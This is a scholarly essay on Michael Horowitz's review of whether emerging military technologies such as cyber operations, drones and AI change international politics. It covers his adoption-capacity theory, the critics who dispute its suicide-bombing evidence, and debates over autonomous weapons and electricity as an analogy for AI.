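# Horowitz's "Do Emerging Military Technologies Matter for International Politics?" and Its Application to AI

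## The question, and the theory Horowitz brought to it (2010–2015)

*Do Emerging Military Technologies Matter for International Politics?* (2020) is a review article in the *Annual Review of Political Science* by Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. It covers research on cyber operations, drones and artificial intelligence (AI). Horowitz asks whether such new technologies change power and conflict between states. He finds that scholars disagree about the consequences but tend to agree that these depend on how well military organizations, whether of states or of nonstate groups, can use the technology in situations that matter and for political ends. He also warns that newer technologies are harder to study because they have left less evidence than decades-old ones.

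Horowitz had published a general version of that answer ten years earlier. His book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which won three academic prizes, sets out a theory of how new ways of fighting spread and who gains when they do. He later worked on the problem in government. The interviewers in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* introduced him as a former deputy assistant secretary of defense under President Biden, responsible for force development and emerging capabilities.

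### Technologies and military innovations

The *balance of power* is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. A new technology can shift it directly, by helping a country win wars, or indirectly, through the economy that pays for the armed forces. How far it shifts depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology or a way of fighting from its first user to others. Diffusion often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few actors who tolerate risk adopt it first, then the majority, then the stragglers. The first user has a *first-mover advantage* only as long as rivals cannot copy what it has.

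The theorist Kenneth Waltz suggested that states copy one another's military technology quickly. If so, first-mover advantages would be brief, and new weapons would seldom upset the balance of power for long. Horowitz (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that later research found the matter far more complicated. In his own theory, he tries to say when copying is fast and when it is slow.

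That theory covers the spread of military innovations as well as hardware. A *military innovation* is a major change in how a military organizes and fights, meant to turn its capabilities into more power. In the mid-19th century every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine these technologies to project power rapidly, an innovation that other armies then reorganized to copy. Another innovation was the German army's combination of tanks, a technology from the First World War, with other arms in the Second.

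An innovation also needs a moment when the rest of the world sees what it can do. Horowitz calls this the demonstration point. For nuclear weapons it was the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Money and organization

*Adoption-capacity theory* is Horowitz's claim that an innovation's financial and organizational demands determine how fast it spreads and who gains power from it. An actor's *adoption capacity* is the money and organizational ability it has to meet those demands.

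Financial demand depends mainly on the cost of each unit of hardware, but also on whether the technology has civilian uses. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted to ship goods, so no country gained a lasting lead. Stealth technology has only military uses and is expensive and complex, so few countries can imitate it.

Organizational demand is harder to pin down. Horowitz borrows from business research on why successful firms stumble when their industry changes. A firm that is very good at one way of working has staff, routines and careers that depend on it, and these get in the way when the work itself has to change. He uses the term *organizational capital* for an organization's ability to absorb disruptive change. In a military it shows in doctrine, education and training. He proposes three indicators, and the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of the work describes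 how he measures each for states:

- **Experimentation.** A military that spends more on research and on trying out disruptive ideas should adopt more easily. Horowitz takes the figures from budgets.
- **Critical task.** This is what an organization thinks it is for. A broad answer leaves room for new methods, while a narrow one ties the organization to its existing methods. Horowitz reads internal documents to judge it. His example of a harmful critical task is the US Army in Vietnam, whose attachment to overwhelming firepower led to search-and-destroy missions and body counts and made counterinsurgency harder to learn.
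- **Age.** Older organizations accumulate layers of decision, and people who can block a change that would devalue their expertise. For states, Horowitz counts the years since the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost, on the view that such shocks clear away the old hierarchy.

Horowitz estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first mover had. A state adopts an innovation successfully if it has both the money and the organizational capital required, and extra money does not make up for a lack of organizational capital.

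The theory is circular, and explains nothing, if the only sign that a military had the capacity to adopt an innovation is that it adopted it. The Yale reviewer presses this point, complaining that Horowitz never properly defines organizational capital. The reviewer adds that age could have the opposite effect, since an old organization may be old because it has adapted well. Horowitz recognized the danger of circularity, and in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), an article on terrorist groups, he insists on measuring capacity just before an innovation appears, separately from what happens afterwards. This is the right remedy in principle, but whether it works depends on the indicators, and the later dispute over the theory is largely about one of them.

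Two rules link the demands to the balance of power. Costly innovations tend to strengthen states that are already rich and powerful, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require major reorganization spread slowly, so whoever masters them keeps the lead longer, and that may well not be the leading powers. Together, the rules give four combinations.

| Money needed | Reorganization needed | Horowitz's case | What the theory implies |
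|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Aircraft carriers | Very few adopt; a rich state that can also reorganize keeps a long lead |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | Rich states gain, and the gap between major powers and the rest widens |
| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Newer, more flexible actors gain on established ones |
| Low | Low | None | Rapid spread, a short lead, and trouble for the existing powers |

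Battleships, the fourth case in the book, fall in the middle on both counts. They also show how a leader's existing strength can become a burden. Reviewing *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Albert Chavez recounts Horowitz's argument that the dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship, helped Germany gain on Britain after initially lagging behind, because Germany had no large obsolete fleet to convert or abandon.

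An innovation can also move from one row to another. Nuclear weapons, for example, become cheaper to acquire as knowledge and trained scientists spread, so new adopters can get them. Horowitz also expects slow diffusion to make wars lopsided and therefore shorter, and fast diffusion to make them more intense because both sides have the innovation.

### The aircraft carrier

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw carriers as a way to support them, with aircraft spotting targets for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies, which had less invested in the battleship, used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. This use of the carrier was the innovation that transformed naval warfare, and Britain did not get the first-mover advantage even though it had the technology first.

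Admirals who had made their careers in battleships found the idea of a mobile airfield hard to accept. Even after accepting it, a navy has to learn to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft from it, and coordinate all this with its other vessels. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Al Jundi notes in a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* that the Soviet navy had financial resources and experts who had learned from German experience, yet still could not seriously challenge American naval power. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to become competent.

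A state that cannot adopt an innovation still has choices. It can look for a counter, as most countries have done with aircraft carriers, and far more have acquired submarines and anti-ship missiles than carriers. The state can also ally with others against the leader, which political scientists call balancing, or side with the leader, which they call bandwagoning. Or it can declare itself neutral or drop out of the competition. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons sided with the United States instead, accepting the obligations of an alliance rather than the cost of a weapons program. An innovation can therefore change alliances even among states that never adopt it.

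The carrier fits the theory well, though partly because Horowitz defines success so strictly. The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz counts almost nothing less than an American-style carrier group as adoption, and that France's smaller *Charles de Gaulle* is a reasonable success by any ordinary standard. A sliding scale would be fairer to such cases and would reduce the contrast between the United States and everyone else, but the Soviet navy would still count as a failure.

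A more basic objection is that the theory covers what states can do and largely leaves out what they want. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, and South Korea gave up its nuclear program once the United States extended its protection. Motive seems to explain both outcomes better than capacity does. Horowitz answers that motive may predict who will try but not who will succeed, and he never claims that capacity explains everything. That answer works when we can see an actor try and fail, as the Soviet navy did. It is much weaker when an actor never tries, and most terrorist groups never tried suicide bombing.

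### The dispute over suicide bombing

Suicide bombing is Horowitz's example of an innovation that is cheap but organizationally demanding. A common estimate puts the materials for one bomb at about $150, but a group also has to find people willing to kill themselves, train them for something other than escaping and resisting interrogation, and accept the loss of members. Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that ran the first sustained campaign, began using the tactic in 1982, the year it formed, before it had settled habits. The Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, judged its operations partly by whether its own volunteers survived, and never adopted suicide bombing.

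To test the pattern, Horowitz started from a database of 823 terrorist groups and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing. He measured organizational capital by a group's age and found that younger groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. In his simplest statistical model, each additional year of age lowers the odds of adoption by about 6 percent.

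In the fuller model, the finding holds only for religiously motivated groups. Their estimated probability of adoption is 50 to 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. Among other groups, the probability is low throughout and doesn't vary significantly with age. Horowitz argues that the know-how spread from group to group through religious networks, so only groups inside them had a real chance to use their flexibility. He has some good evidence for the networks. Al Qaeda sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed the US embassies in East Africa in 1998, despite their theological differences.

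Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, also political scientists, reanalysed the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered him and restated their objections in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

Their most damaging point is about how Horowitz measured age. He counted from the year a group formed to 2006, whether or not the group still existed, so the variable records only when a group formed. Two groups that each lasted a single year, one formed in 2005 and the other in 1983, therefore get ages of 1 and 23. Under the coefficients of Horowitz's simplest model, the first has a 38 percent chance of adopting and the second 13 percent, although neither had time to grow a bureaucracy.

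The groups' founding dates matter because 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These groups may have been flexible because they were young, as Horowitz's theory requires. Or people who already wanted to carry out suicide attacks may have founded groups to do so, in which case flexibility doesn't explain the adoption. Horowitz anticipated part of this problem in his 2010 article, which included a table of each adopter's age when it first used the tactic. He argued that adopters were young even in the early years. But only about a dozen of the adoptions in that table predate 2001, and more than half fall between 2003 and 2006, so the early pattern rests on very few groups.

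The third objection concerns motive. Horowitz assumed that all terrorist groups have reason to consider a tactic that seems to work, because they live under constant threat of extinction. On that assumption, any group that did not adopt suicide attacks appears to have been unable to. Gilli and Gilli added a measure of motive, the number of armoured vehicles the enemy state had per hundred soldiers, reasoning that a well-protected enemy gives a group more reason to turn to suicide attacks. With that control, Horowitz's key variable was not significant at the conventional 5 percent level in 7 of their 9 models.

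In the passages of his reply that Gilli and Gilli quote, Horowitz defends measuring a group's founding date. He says the theory's core prediction is that groups founded before 1981 should be less likely to adopt the innovation than groups founded later, because the older groups had formed their habits before it existed. He also tried another measure of age, controlled for each group's last year of activity, and dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987.

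This position is coherent, but it involves a large concession. A group that existed from 1987 to 1997 saw the suicide campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas, while one that existed from 1977 to 1987 saw few suicide attacks. The later group would be more likely to adopt suicide bombing even if the two were equally flexible, because it had more examples to learn from. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of having more examples.

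Horowitz is more convincing on motive. He points out that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations, and sometimes buses, so a count of armoured vehicles is an odd measure of how well protected the targets are. The vehicle data also stop in 2001, before most of the groups adopted suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli concede that the measure is imperfect, but reply that 76.7 percent of suicide attacks hit security or political targets, which are usually well guarded, and that their result holds after controlling for national wealth. Even so, a variable that loses statistical significance when a rough control is added may still have some effect.

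The two sides also disagreed about group size. Gilli and Gilli thought it a better sign of rigidity than age. Horowitz answered that his theory gives no reason to expect size to matter, although he had suggested in a footnote to his 2010 article that larger groups might be slower to adopt. Gilli and Gilli tested size and found either no effect or a positive one, and Horowitz got much the same result when he reran the test. He suggested that a group may need to be large enough to adopt and small enough to innovate, which is plausible but is a new hypothesis.

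Gilli and Gilli conclude that the evidence on suicide bombing is "at best insufficient" to support the theory and may contradict it. They seem right that it is insufficient. This weakens the theory more than the loss of one case in four would suggest, because suicide bombing was the book's example of a cheap innovation that favours flexible newcomers over established organizations. The evidence about carriers still stands, but carriers are expensive, so we cannot learn from them what happens when almost anyone can afford the hardware.

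Both critics still call the book a cornerstone of research on how military innovations spread, and they say that organizational factors matter for military innovations in general. In separate work that draws on Horowitz's ideas, they found that organizational challenges do hold back the spread of drone warfare.

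## What the 2020 review says about cyber operations, drones and AI

Horowitz found agreement that military organizations are important. That claim may be too easy to accept, since hardly anyone would deny that a weapon matters little if its owner uses it badly. To predict anything from the claim, a researcher still has to avoid circular reasoning.

The claim rules out predicting military capability from wealth alone. Schneider (2023), in *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, points out that many political scientists do this, using measures of economic capacity and GDP. In the history of American unmanned systems, from torpedoes to drones, Schneider finds that money and technical progress often mattered less than what the armed services thought they were for.

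A review article can show where specialists agree, but not that they are right, because it adds no new cases and studies that draw on the same few wars are likely to reach similar conclusions. The amount of evidence available also varied considerably between cyber operations, drones and AI, the three technologies in Horowitz's review.

### Cyber operations

A cyber operation uses computer networks to steal an opponent's information or to disrupt or damage the systems the opponent relies on. Scholars disagree even about what to compare it with. In Lin-Greenberg's *Emerging Technology + International Security* (2024), the opening lecture of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the question of whether it is war, espionage or something else comes before the question of whether it favors the attacker.

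Some argue that cyber operations favor the attacker, who needs only one flaw and can often hide its identity, while a defender has to close every flaw. If that is right, striking first is an advantage and crises become more dangerous. Dvir (2020), in *Modern Technology & International Relations*, a lecture at Texas A&M University, cites Russia's operations against Estonia and Georgia as evidence for those who think cyber weapons make a major difference.

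But an attacker has to do much more than find a flaw. To blind an air-defense network at a particular hour, the attacker has to understand the network, get in, stay unnoticed and coordinate with the pilots who will fly through the gap. Dvir says attacks are harder than they sound because they take expertise, operational capacity and resources. How the defender is organized also matters, since many attacks succeed because computer users make ordinary mistakes. Dvir describes the overall effect of cyber operations on warfare and escalation between 2001 and 2014 as limited. That record is short and early, though, and the limited effect could mean that the tools were weak or that states kept the best ones in reserve.

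Software is cheap, yet Dvir found no evidence of cyberattacks by terrorists as of 2020 and attributes this partly to how little they knew about the technology. That explanation would put hacking with suicide bombing among Horowitz's innovations that are cheap but hard to adopt. The same doubt about motive applies, because a group that can get what it wants with explosives may never have tried to learn hacking.

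Cyber weapons look poorly suited to coercion, which means getting an opponent to do something, or to stop, by threatening harm. A threat works better if the target believes it, but a state that reveals how it would break into a network gives the target a chance to repair the flaw. Some officials have still been optimistic. Herbert Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, cites research by Heidi Demarest, Tyler Jost and Robert Schub, who trace this optimism to the military's organizational culture rather than to expertise in cyber operations. So an organization's culture can affect how its members judge a weapon as well as how they use it.

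### Drones

The early debate about drones was mostly about remotely flown aircraft like the American Predator, which can watch an area for hours before firing a missile. In *The Consequences of Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined the possible effects of drones separately for different settings, including counterterrorism, wars between states, deterrence and coercive diplomacy. According to Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict*, they found that drones had changed counterterrorism considerably and could make disputed borders safer by letting states watch them, but that technological limitations made drones less likely to affect wars between countries. Lawfare, a national-security website, welcomed the paper as a corrective to an apocalyptic debate and called drones "evolutionary, not transformational".

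Much of that verdict rests on the limitations of one generation of aircraft. Schneider notes that the wars after September 11, 2001 led the United States to fund remotely controlled aircraft at the expense of long-range missiles and other systems that might be more useful against an enemy with strong air defenses. Slow drones do well where nobody can shoot them down, but drone designs and the ways armies use them change. By November 2020, press reports cited in Calcara and Gilli (2022) were describing drones as the "magic bullet" behind Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia. Such reports are weak evidence of how effective drones were, but they show how quickly the question reopened.

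Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann asked what drones change for states that can use them. Their findings are compatible with those of Gilli and Gilli, who found organizational obstacles that affect how many states can do so. Dvir stresses that successful strikes depend on good human intelligence. Strikes based on bad intelligence can turn the local population against the attacker and help insurgents recruit. Lin reports that critics similarly attribute Ukraine's successes with drones partly to Western intelligence, steady logistics and experienced operators.

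It is harder to tell whether drones make war more likely, because removing the risk to pilots has two opposing effects. A government may use force more readily, but it also has less reason to retaliate when it loses a drone, since nobody has died. Drones could therefore produce more small clashes and fewer large ones, and a study that counts clashes without considering their size would miss the second effect.

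Schneider's account of how the US military came to use armed drones is the best evidence here that organizations shape the outcome. General Atomics invested in the Predator drone largely without a push from the Pentagon. Many people resisted arming it, but James Roche, then secretary of the air force, recalled that the step seemed less risky after the attacks of September 11. The air force then adopted remotely piloted aircraft on a far larger scale than the other services, even though fighter pilots had great influence in it. Schneider attributes this to rivalry between the services. As the newest service, the air force was anxious to justify its existence, and it preferred adopting a technology it disliked to letting another service take over the mission.

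This evidence only partly supports adoption-capacity theory. As the theory predicts, a service's critical task, or view of its own purpose, held back a technology that was affordable and worked. The newest service also adopted most eagerly, as Horowitz's indicator of age would predict, but it did so out of insecurity rather than flexibility, and only after an outside shock. Someone who measured the air force's organizational capital in 2000 would probably not have foreseen what it did with drones over the next decade. War had forced a similar change on the US Navy, which neglected torpedoes after the First World War and resumed developing them only during the Second.

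### AI and the shortage of evidence

Horowitz is more tentative about AI than about cyber operations and drones, which were already part of military and intelligence work. There was little AI warfare to observe in 2020, and he describes a new line of scholarship on AI's potential to shape future warfare. This fits his 2018 article, which compared AI to enabling technologies such as electricity rather than to any single weapon.

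Lin-Greenberg lists three obstacles to studying technologies at this stage. The technologies have a short operational history, the data are often secret, and nobody can observe the same war with and without the technology, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Immaturity adds another difficulty because armies may eventually use a different version from the one researchers study. A review of six essays on the subject, published by the scholarly forum ISSF, praised them for building on established theories of technology in war and added that they showed how much scholars still had to learn about its effects on conflict.

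Dvir suggests several ways to study an emerging technology: measuring people's attitudes to it, adding it to existing research on war, applying general theories of international politics to it, or deriving predictions from a formal model and testing them on the few cases available. Dvir's lecture also uses the American bombing of North Vietnam as an example of historical analogy. Between 1965 and 1968 the United States escalated gradually, moving from industrial to military targets and then to infrastructure. Technology had little to do with this escalation, and the bombers often failed to destroy their targets despite repeated missions. By 1972 they had laser-guided bombs and could attack new kinds of target.

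The comparison helps separate two views of how technology leads to escalation. In the first, technology causes escalation directly, for instance by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first. In the second, leaders decide to escalate for political reasons and technology lets them do it. Vietnam fits the second view better, since escalation began years before the accurate bombs arrived. We cannot tell from this case how much the bombs added in 1972, because by then the United States had a different president and was responding to a large North Vietnamese offensive. We also cannot conclude that AI will work like a guided bomb, because AI is still immature and we know little about how similar the two are.

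War games allow comparisons that the historical record doesn't provide. Lin-Greenberg has used experimental games to study drones and escalation. In such a game, the organizer can present one group with the loss of a drone and another with the loss of a piloted aircraft, keep everything else the same, and compare the responses. However, the players know that nobody will die and no voters will punish them.

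*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, who chose how far to rely on an AI-based decision aid in a national-security scenario. As exposure to AI increased, reliance rose over part of the range and fell over another. The researchers defined exposure as a mixture of general familiarity, concrete knowledge and firsthand experience. People with more positive attitudes to AI were more likely to trust its recommendation over a human analyst's.

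This finding is useful for a theory about organizations because it suggests that two militaries with the same software could use it differently depending on what their people know. But the survey measures the attitudes of individuals answering alone, without time pressure or orders. The agreement Horowitz reports is about what organizations do, with their training, procedures and chains of command.

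### Why militaries overrate new technologies

When data are scarce, researchers rely on what officers and officials say about a weapon's promise. Lin, a research scholar at Stanford University, gives good reason not to, arguing that the American military expects too much of new technologies in the short run and too little in the long run.

One of Horowitz's examples of an expensive disappointment is the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of explosives. The US Navy spent about $500 million on it over fifteen years, and officials and contractors called it revolutionary. It wore out its barrels, fired slowly and needed more electricity than ships could easily supply, and the navy cancelled it in 2021. Another example is a laser carried on a converted 747, which a former secretary of the air force thought might rank with the atomic bomb. The Pentagon mothballed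 the aircraft in 2011 because a fleet of them would have had to circle inside enemy airspace waiting for a missile launch.

Lin's most instructive case for the balance of power is the American deployment, in the early 1970s, of missiles that carried several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. Policymakers assumed that nobody would match American skill at miniaturization for a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own version, and because its missiles were larger, each could carry more warheads. Either side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. The weapon worked, but American planners had badly overestimated their first-mover advantage, and deploying it left the United States less secure.

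Lin finds the causes in individuals, military culture and bureaucracies. People hold evidence they dislike to a higher standard than evidence they like. The armed forces admire a can-do spirit, which makes doubts about engineering sound like defeatism. A study of the US Army's Future Combat System, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors that cost at least $19 billion before its cancellation, found that managers kept up a positive attitude instead of dwelling on problems. Managers also have to protect their budgets, and candor about a struggling program can get it cancelled. An outsider usually cannot tell whether an optimistic manager is mistaken or defending the program, but the manager's testimony is unreliable either way.

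People can also underestimate a new technology. In 1977 government auditors criticized the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its future users had not formally established a need for it. According to Schneider, the air force nearly cut it several times because it preferred bombs that a pilot guides by laser. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Lin writes that the American military now worries that it depends on GPS too much.

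These cases show that enthusiasm about a technology is a poor guide to its results, but they don't show how often such enthusiasm is mistaken, because Lin mostly picked technologies with grand claims and disappointing results. To find an error rate, he would also need to count the successes, including the stealth aircraft and precision weapons that he credits with helping to win the 1991 war so quickly. He also writes only about the United States, which relies on technology more than most countries do.

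Lin treats AI separately, as a technology that organizes other equipment and so avoids some of the physical limits that made the rail gun fail. He judges each use of AI individually. The successes he cites include a US Air Force system that predicts part failures across more than 3,000 aircraft. The failures include an experimental program that learned to recognize missiles from images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When shown several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was correct about 25 percent of the time, and it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. Because the program was a narrow image classifier, its errors are poor evidence about the general-purpose models of 2026. Lin's broader point, which doesn't depend on this example, is that developers can rewrite software quickly, but a military still has to test it, certify it and learn to work with it.

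### How later work uses the review

The review's clearest influence is in teaching. According to the reading list on MIT OpenCourseWare, Lin-Greenberg assigned it for the first session of the MIT course in fall 2024, together with an article on what counts as an emerging technology. His lecture draws on the review, crediting Horowitz on how scholars should study new technologies and whether these are transformational. Dvir assigned it in *POLS318 Theories of IR* in 2020, the year it appeared.

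The review's influence on research is harder to trace, because a citation can mean very little. *Engines of Power* (2021), a paper on AI and electricity as military technologies, lists the review in its bibliography alongside Horowitz's 2010 book. Lin cites the review in a footnote to the claim that precise, advanced weapons strengthen deterrence by showing that a state is able and willing to act. This claim has little to do with the review's main conclusion, even though Lin's article is largely about how organizations misjudge technology. Schneider's history of unmanned systems is much closer to the review in substance and supports it with evidence about how particular services decided which weapons to develop and which to neglect.

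## The argument applied to AI and autonomous weapons, and its critics (2018–2023)

Horowitz gave his fullest account of AI two years before the review, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The article is about narrow AI, which is built for a limited task such as playing Go or recognizing objects in video. He expected this kind of AI to affect armed forces most over the next two decades. He calls AI an enabler rather than a weapon, because it can steer a vehicle, sort images or help a commander coordinate a battle, much as electricity can power a lamp or a radio. That makes it a *general-purpose technology*, one that keeps improving, has uses across the economy and depends on complementary changes elsewhere.

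Adoption-capacity theory deals with major military innovations, and AI by itself is not one. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that no military had yet used AI in a way that would qualify as such an innovation, and that its use in war was not yet as far along as that of the first tanks in the First World War. He therefore adapted the theory to ask how AI might change fighting, which organizations would be able to use it, and how it would spread.

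### Changes in fighting, and who can make them

AI could speed up fighting even if people still decide when to kill, because software can analyze data and coordinate units faster than a human staff. It could also make larger numbers an advantage again. Since the Second World War, modern militaries have bought fewer and better ships and aircraft, which swarms of cheap, networked machines might overwhelm. The effect would depend on who had the machines. The machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, it and barbed wire helped produce the stalemate of the trenches.

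Horowitz thinks nearly every kind of state has a reason to want military AI. Democracies can risk fewer soldiers, autocracies can rely less on people they distrust, and rich countries with small populations can replace recruits with machines. If he is right, differences in motive should matter less for military AI than they did for suicide bombing.

The ability to use AI will vary more, and Horowitz illustrates this with two American programs. Project Maven used algorithms to analyze video from drones. It did a tedious job faster and threatened nobody's career, so the Pentagon could adopt it fairly easily. The X-47B was an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. An armed successor might have taken over missions from navy aviators, but the navy instead bought the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed fighters. Horowitz attributes that choice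 to bureaucratic resistance and suggests it could be an early sign of American decline.

The contrast fits his theory, but these programs differed in more than the threat they posed to pilots. A stealthy combat aircraft is much more expensive and technically risky than software that labels video, and a navy worried about the range of its fighters had a good reason to buy tankers. We would need evidence of how the navy made its decision to blame the X-47B's fate on resistance.

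### How AI could spread

A self-flying version of the American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, could look exactly the same as the current one because the difference would be in the software. Software is easy to copy, which suggests that military AI should spread quickly, but training an advanced algorithm requires expensive computing hardware. A trained algorithm can run on far less hardware, so most of the cost is in training, and a state can avoid much of it by buying or stealing a finished system.

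If computing power becomes cheap enough, many countries will be able to train their own systems. If it stays too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread mainly through trade, agreements between governments and espionage. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* (2020), Horowitz noted that the relative cost of computing was falling and expected this to help imitators. It does help an imitator reproduce last year's system, but the leader can also use cheaper computing to train a larger one, so the gap closes only if the older system is good enough to fight with.

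The 2018 article describes two scenarios. In the commercial one, military AI is built on technology that companies develop for civilian customers. Firms sell it abroad, competitors copy it, and researchers publish their methods. Google, for example, made its machine-learning software TensorFlow public in 2015. First-mover advantages are therefore short-lived, and companies in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow closely. Horowitz compares this to the late 19th-century competition in steel and chemicals rather than to the space race. When all sides have similar technology, the advantage goes to whoever organizes best. Germany had that advantage in 1940, although Britain and France also had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft.

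In the other scenario, the most important uses have no close civilian equivalent. Few companies need battle-management algorithms, and battlefield software needs protection from enemy hacking and deception. Militaries would develop such systems in secret, and other militaries would struggle to copy them. Scarce computing power would have a similar effect. The United States, China and Russia would outpace other countries, though one of them could still overtake another by reorganizing faster. In a talk summarized by NSI (2020), Horowitz described this as a more two-sided competition in which the leader might lock in its advantage.

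By 2020 Horowitz treated the scenarios as kinds of use that could coexist. He expected most military AI to be the commercial kind, like Maven, and rarer specialized systems to give larger and longer leads. This is more realistic, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because rapid copying of image recognition and slow copying of battle management would both fit it. To keep the argument from becoming circular again, an analyst would have to classify each use before seeing how it spread.

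States have a reason to hurry whether copying is slow or fast. They fear that a rival's lead will last if copying is slow, and they have to move quickly to keep up if it is fast. Rivals' progress is also hard to observe, because software, unlike an aircraft carrier, cannot be seen while it is being built.

### Autonomous weapons and the risk of war

In his 2019 article "When Speed Kills," Horowitz examines how autonomous weapon systems could affect deterrence. An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which describes a talk on the subject, he focuses on these weapons' potential to act faster than weapons under human control and to leave people with less control over decisions in battle.

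Speed can make a crisis more dangerous. A government that expects the enemy's machines to act within seconds may think it is too risky to wait. It might strike first, or hand more decisions to its own machines. But it has a reason to hold back if it doesn't know whether its own weapons will work as intended, or how the enemy has programmed its weapons to respond.

Uncertainty can either slow or speed up arms races. Officers are reluctant to deploy weapons they don't trust, but may do so if they fear that a rival is ahead. Arms control is difficult because governments would have to write binding limits on a technology they do not yet understand. Inspection would also be harder if the autonomous version of a weapon looks like the ordinary one, as with the Reaper. Horowitz concludes that autonomous weapons are unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term, but he is less sure about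 the long term. Altmann and Sauer were more pessimistic in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), warning of arms races and instability in crises.

In *Article Review 137*, a review of the journal issue containing Horowitz's article, Grauer (2020) calls him more circumspect than some of the other contributors. Grauer thinks the issue as a whole shows that predictions of arms races and rapid escalation are unjustified. But he asks when officers' doubts about their own weapons will outweigh civilian leaders' fears about the enemy's. This is the main gap in the argument, because Horowitz identifies opposing pressures without establishing which is stronger, so we cannot say whether autonomous weapons make war more likely.

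Horowitz later gave a partial answer for nuclear weapons. The central claim of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) is that a state's choices depend on its confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its forces to survive can wait for people to check a warning, while one that fears losing them has more reason to automate. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test this claim, and he leaves open what happens between states without nuclear weapons.

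Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, adds to the danger. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. An AI system for detecting such attacks would have to learn largely from simulations, because there is no data from real nuclear wars. An officer in Petrov's position might also be less willing to doubt it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also say in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that good automation could reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide.

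Horowitz has changed his account of when overconfidence is most likely. In the 2020 talk he placed it last, after early hype and then distrust. One of his examples was the American Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In 2026 he associates overconfidence with the early hype, and expects users to trust the technology too little once it has improved. The order affects what a military should do, because experience will help correct early overconfidence, whereas a long record of good performance is a source of danger if overconfidence comes late.

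### The lesson of electricity

Horowitz compares AI to electricity but doesn't study what electricity did to armed forces. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe study this in *Engines of Power*, and they disagree with him about who gains.

Ding and Dafoe start with economic history. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which required better machine tools and a new factory layout. In American industry, electrification took off only in the 1920s, about four decades after the first major inventions. Ding and Dafoe expect general-purpose technologies to change militaries in a similar way, slowly and across many activities, partly through the wider economy.

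Around 1900 many people expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, such as a destructive ray. Militaries instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns. Some of these improvements were modest alone but could be powerful together. On the dreadnought, which Horowitz's book treats as a military innovation in its own right, electrical communications and range finders allowed centralized control of the heavy guns. Even specialists could not foresee all these uses. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever," as Ding and Dafoe recount in an earlier version of their paper.

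Electricity also helped armies indirectly, by making factories more productive. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined, and production on that scale depended on electrified factories.

The military changes took decades. The British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about 15 years to integrate radio fully because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship, which is the kind of delay Horowitz's theory would predict.

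Ding and Dafoe give civilian industry more importance than Horowitz does. Civilians have far more uses for a general-purpose technology than soldiers do, so most of the money and talent goes to civilian work. Before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills. A military therefore needs a large civilian industry to draw on. If the strongest militaries also have the strongest industries, the technology will reinforce the existing balance of power instead of making it more even.

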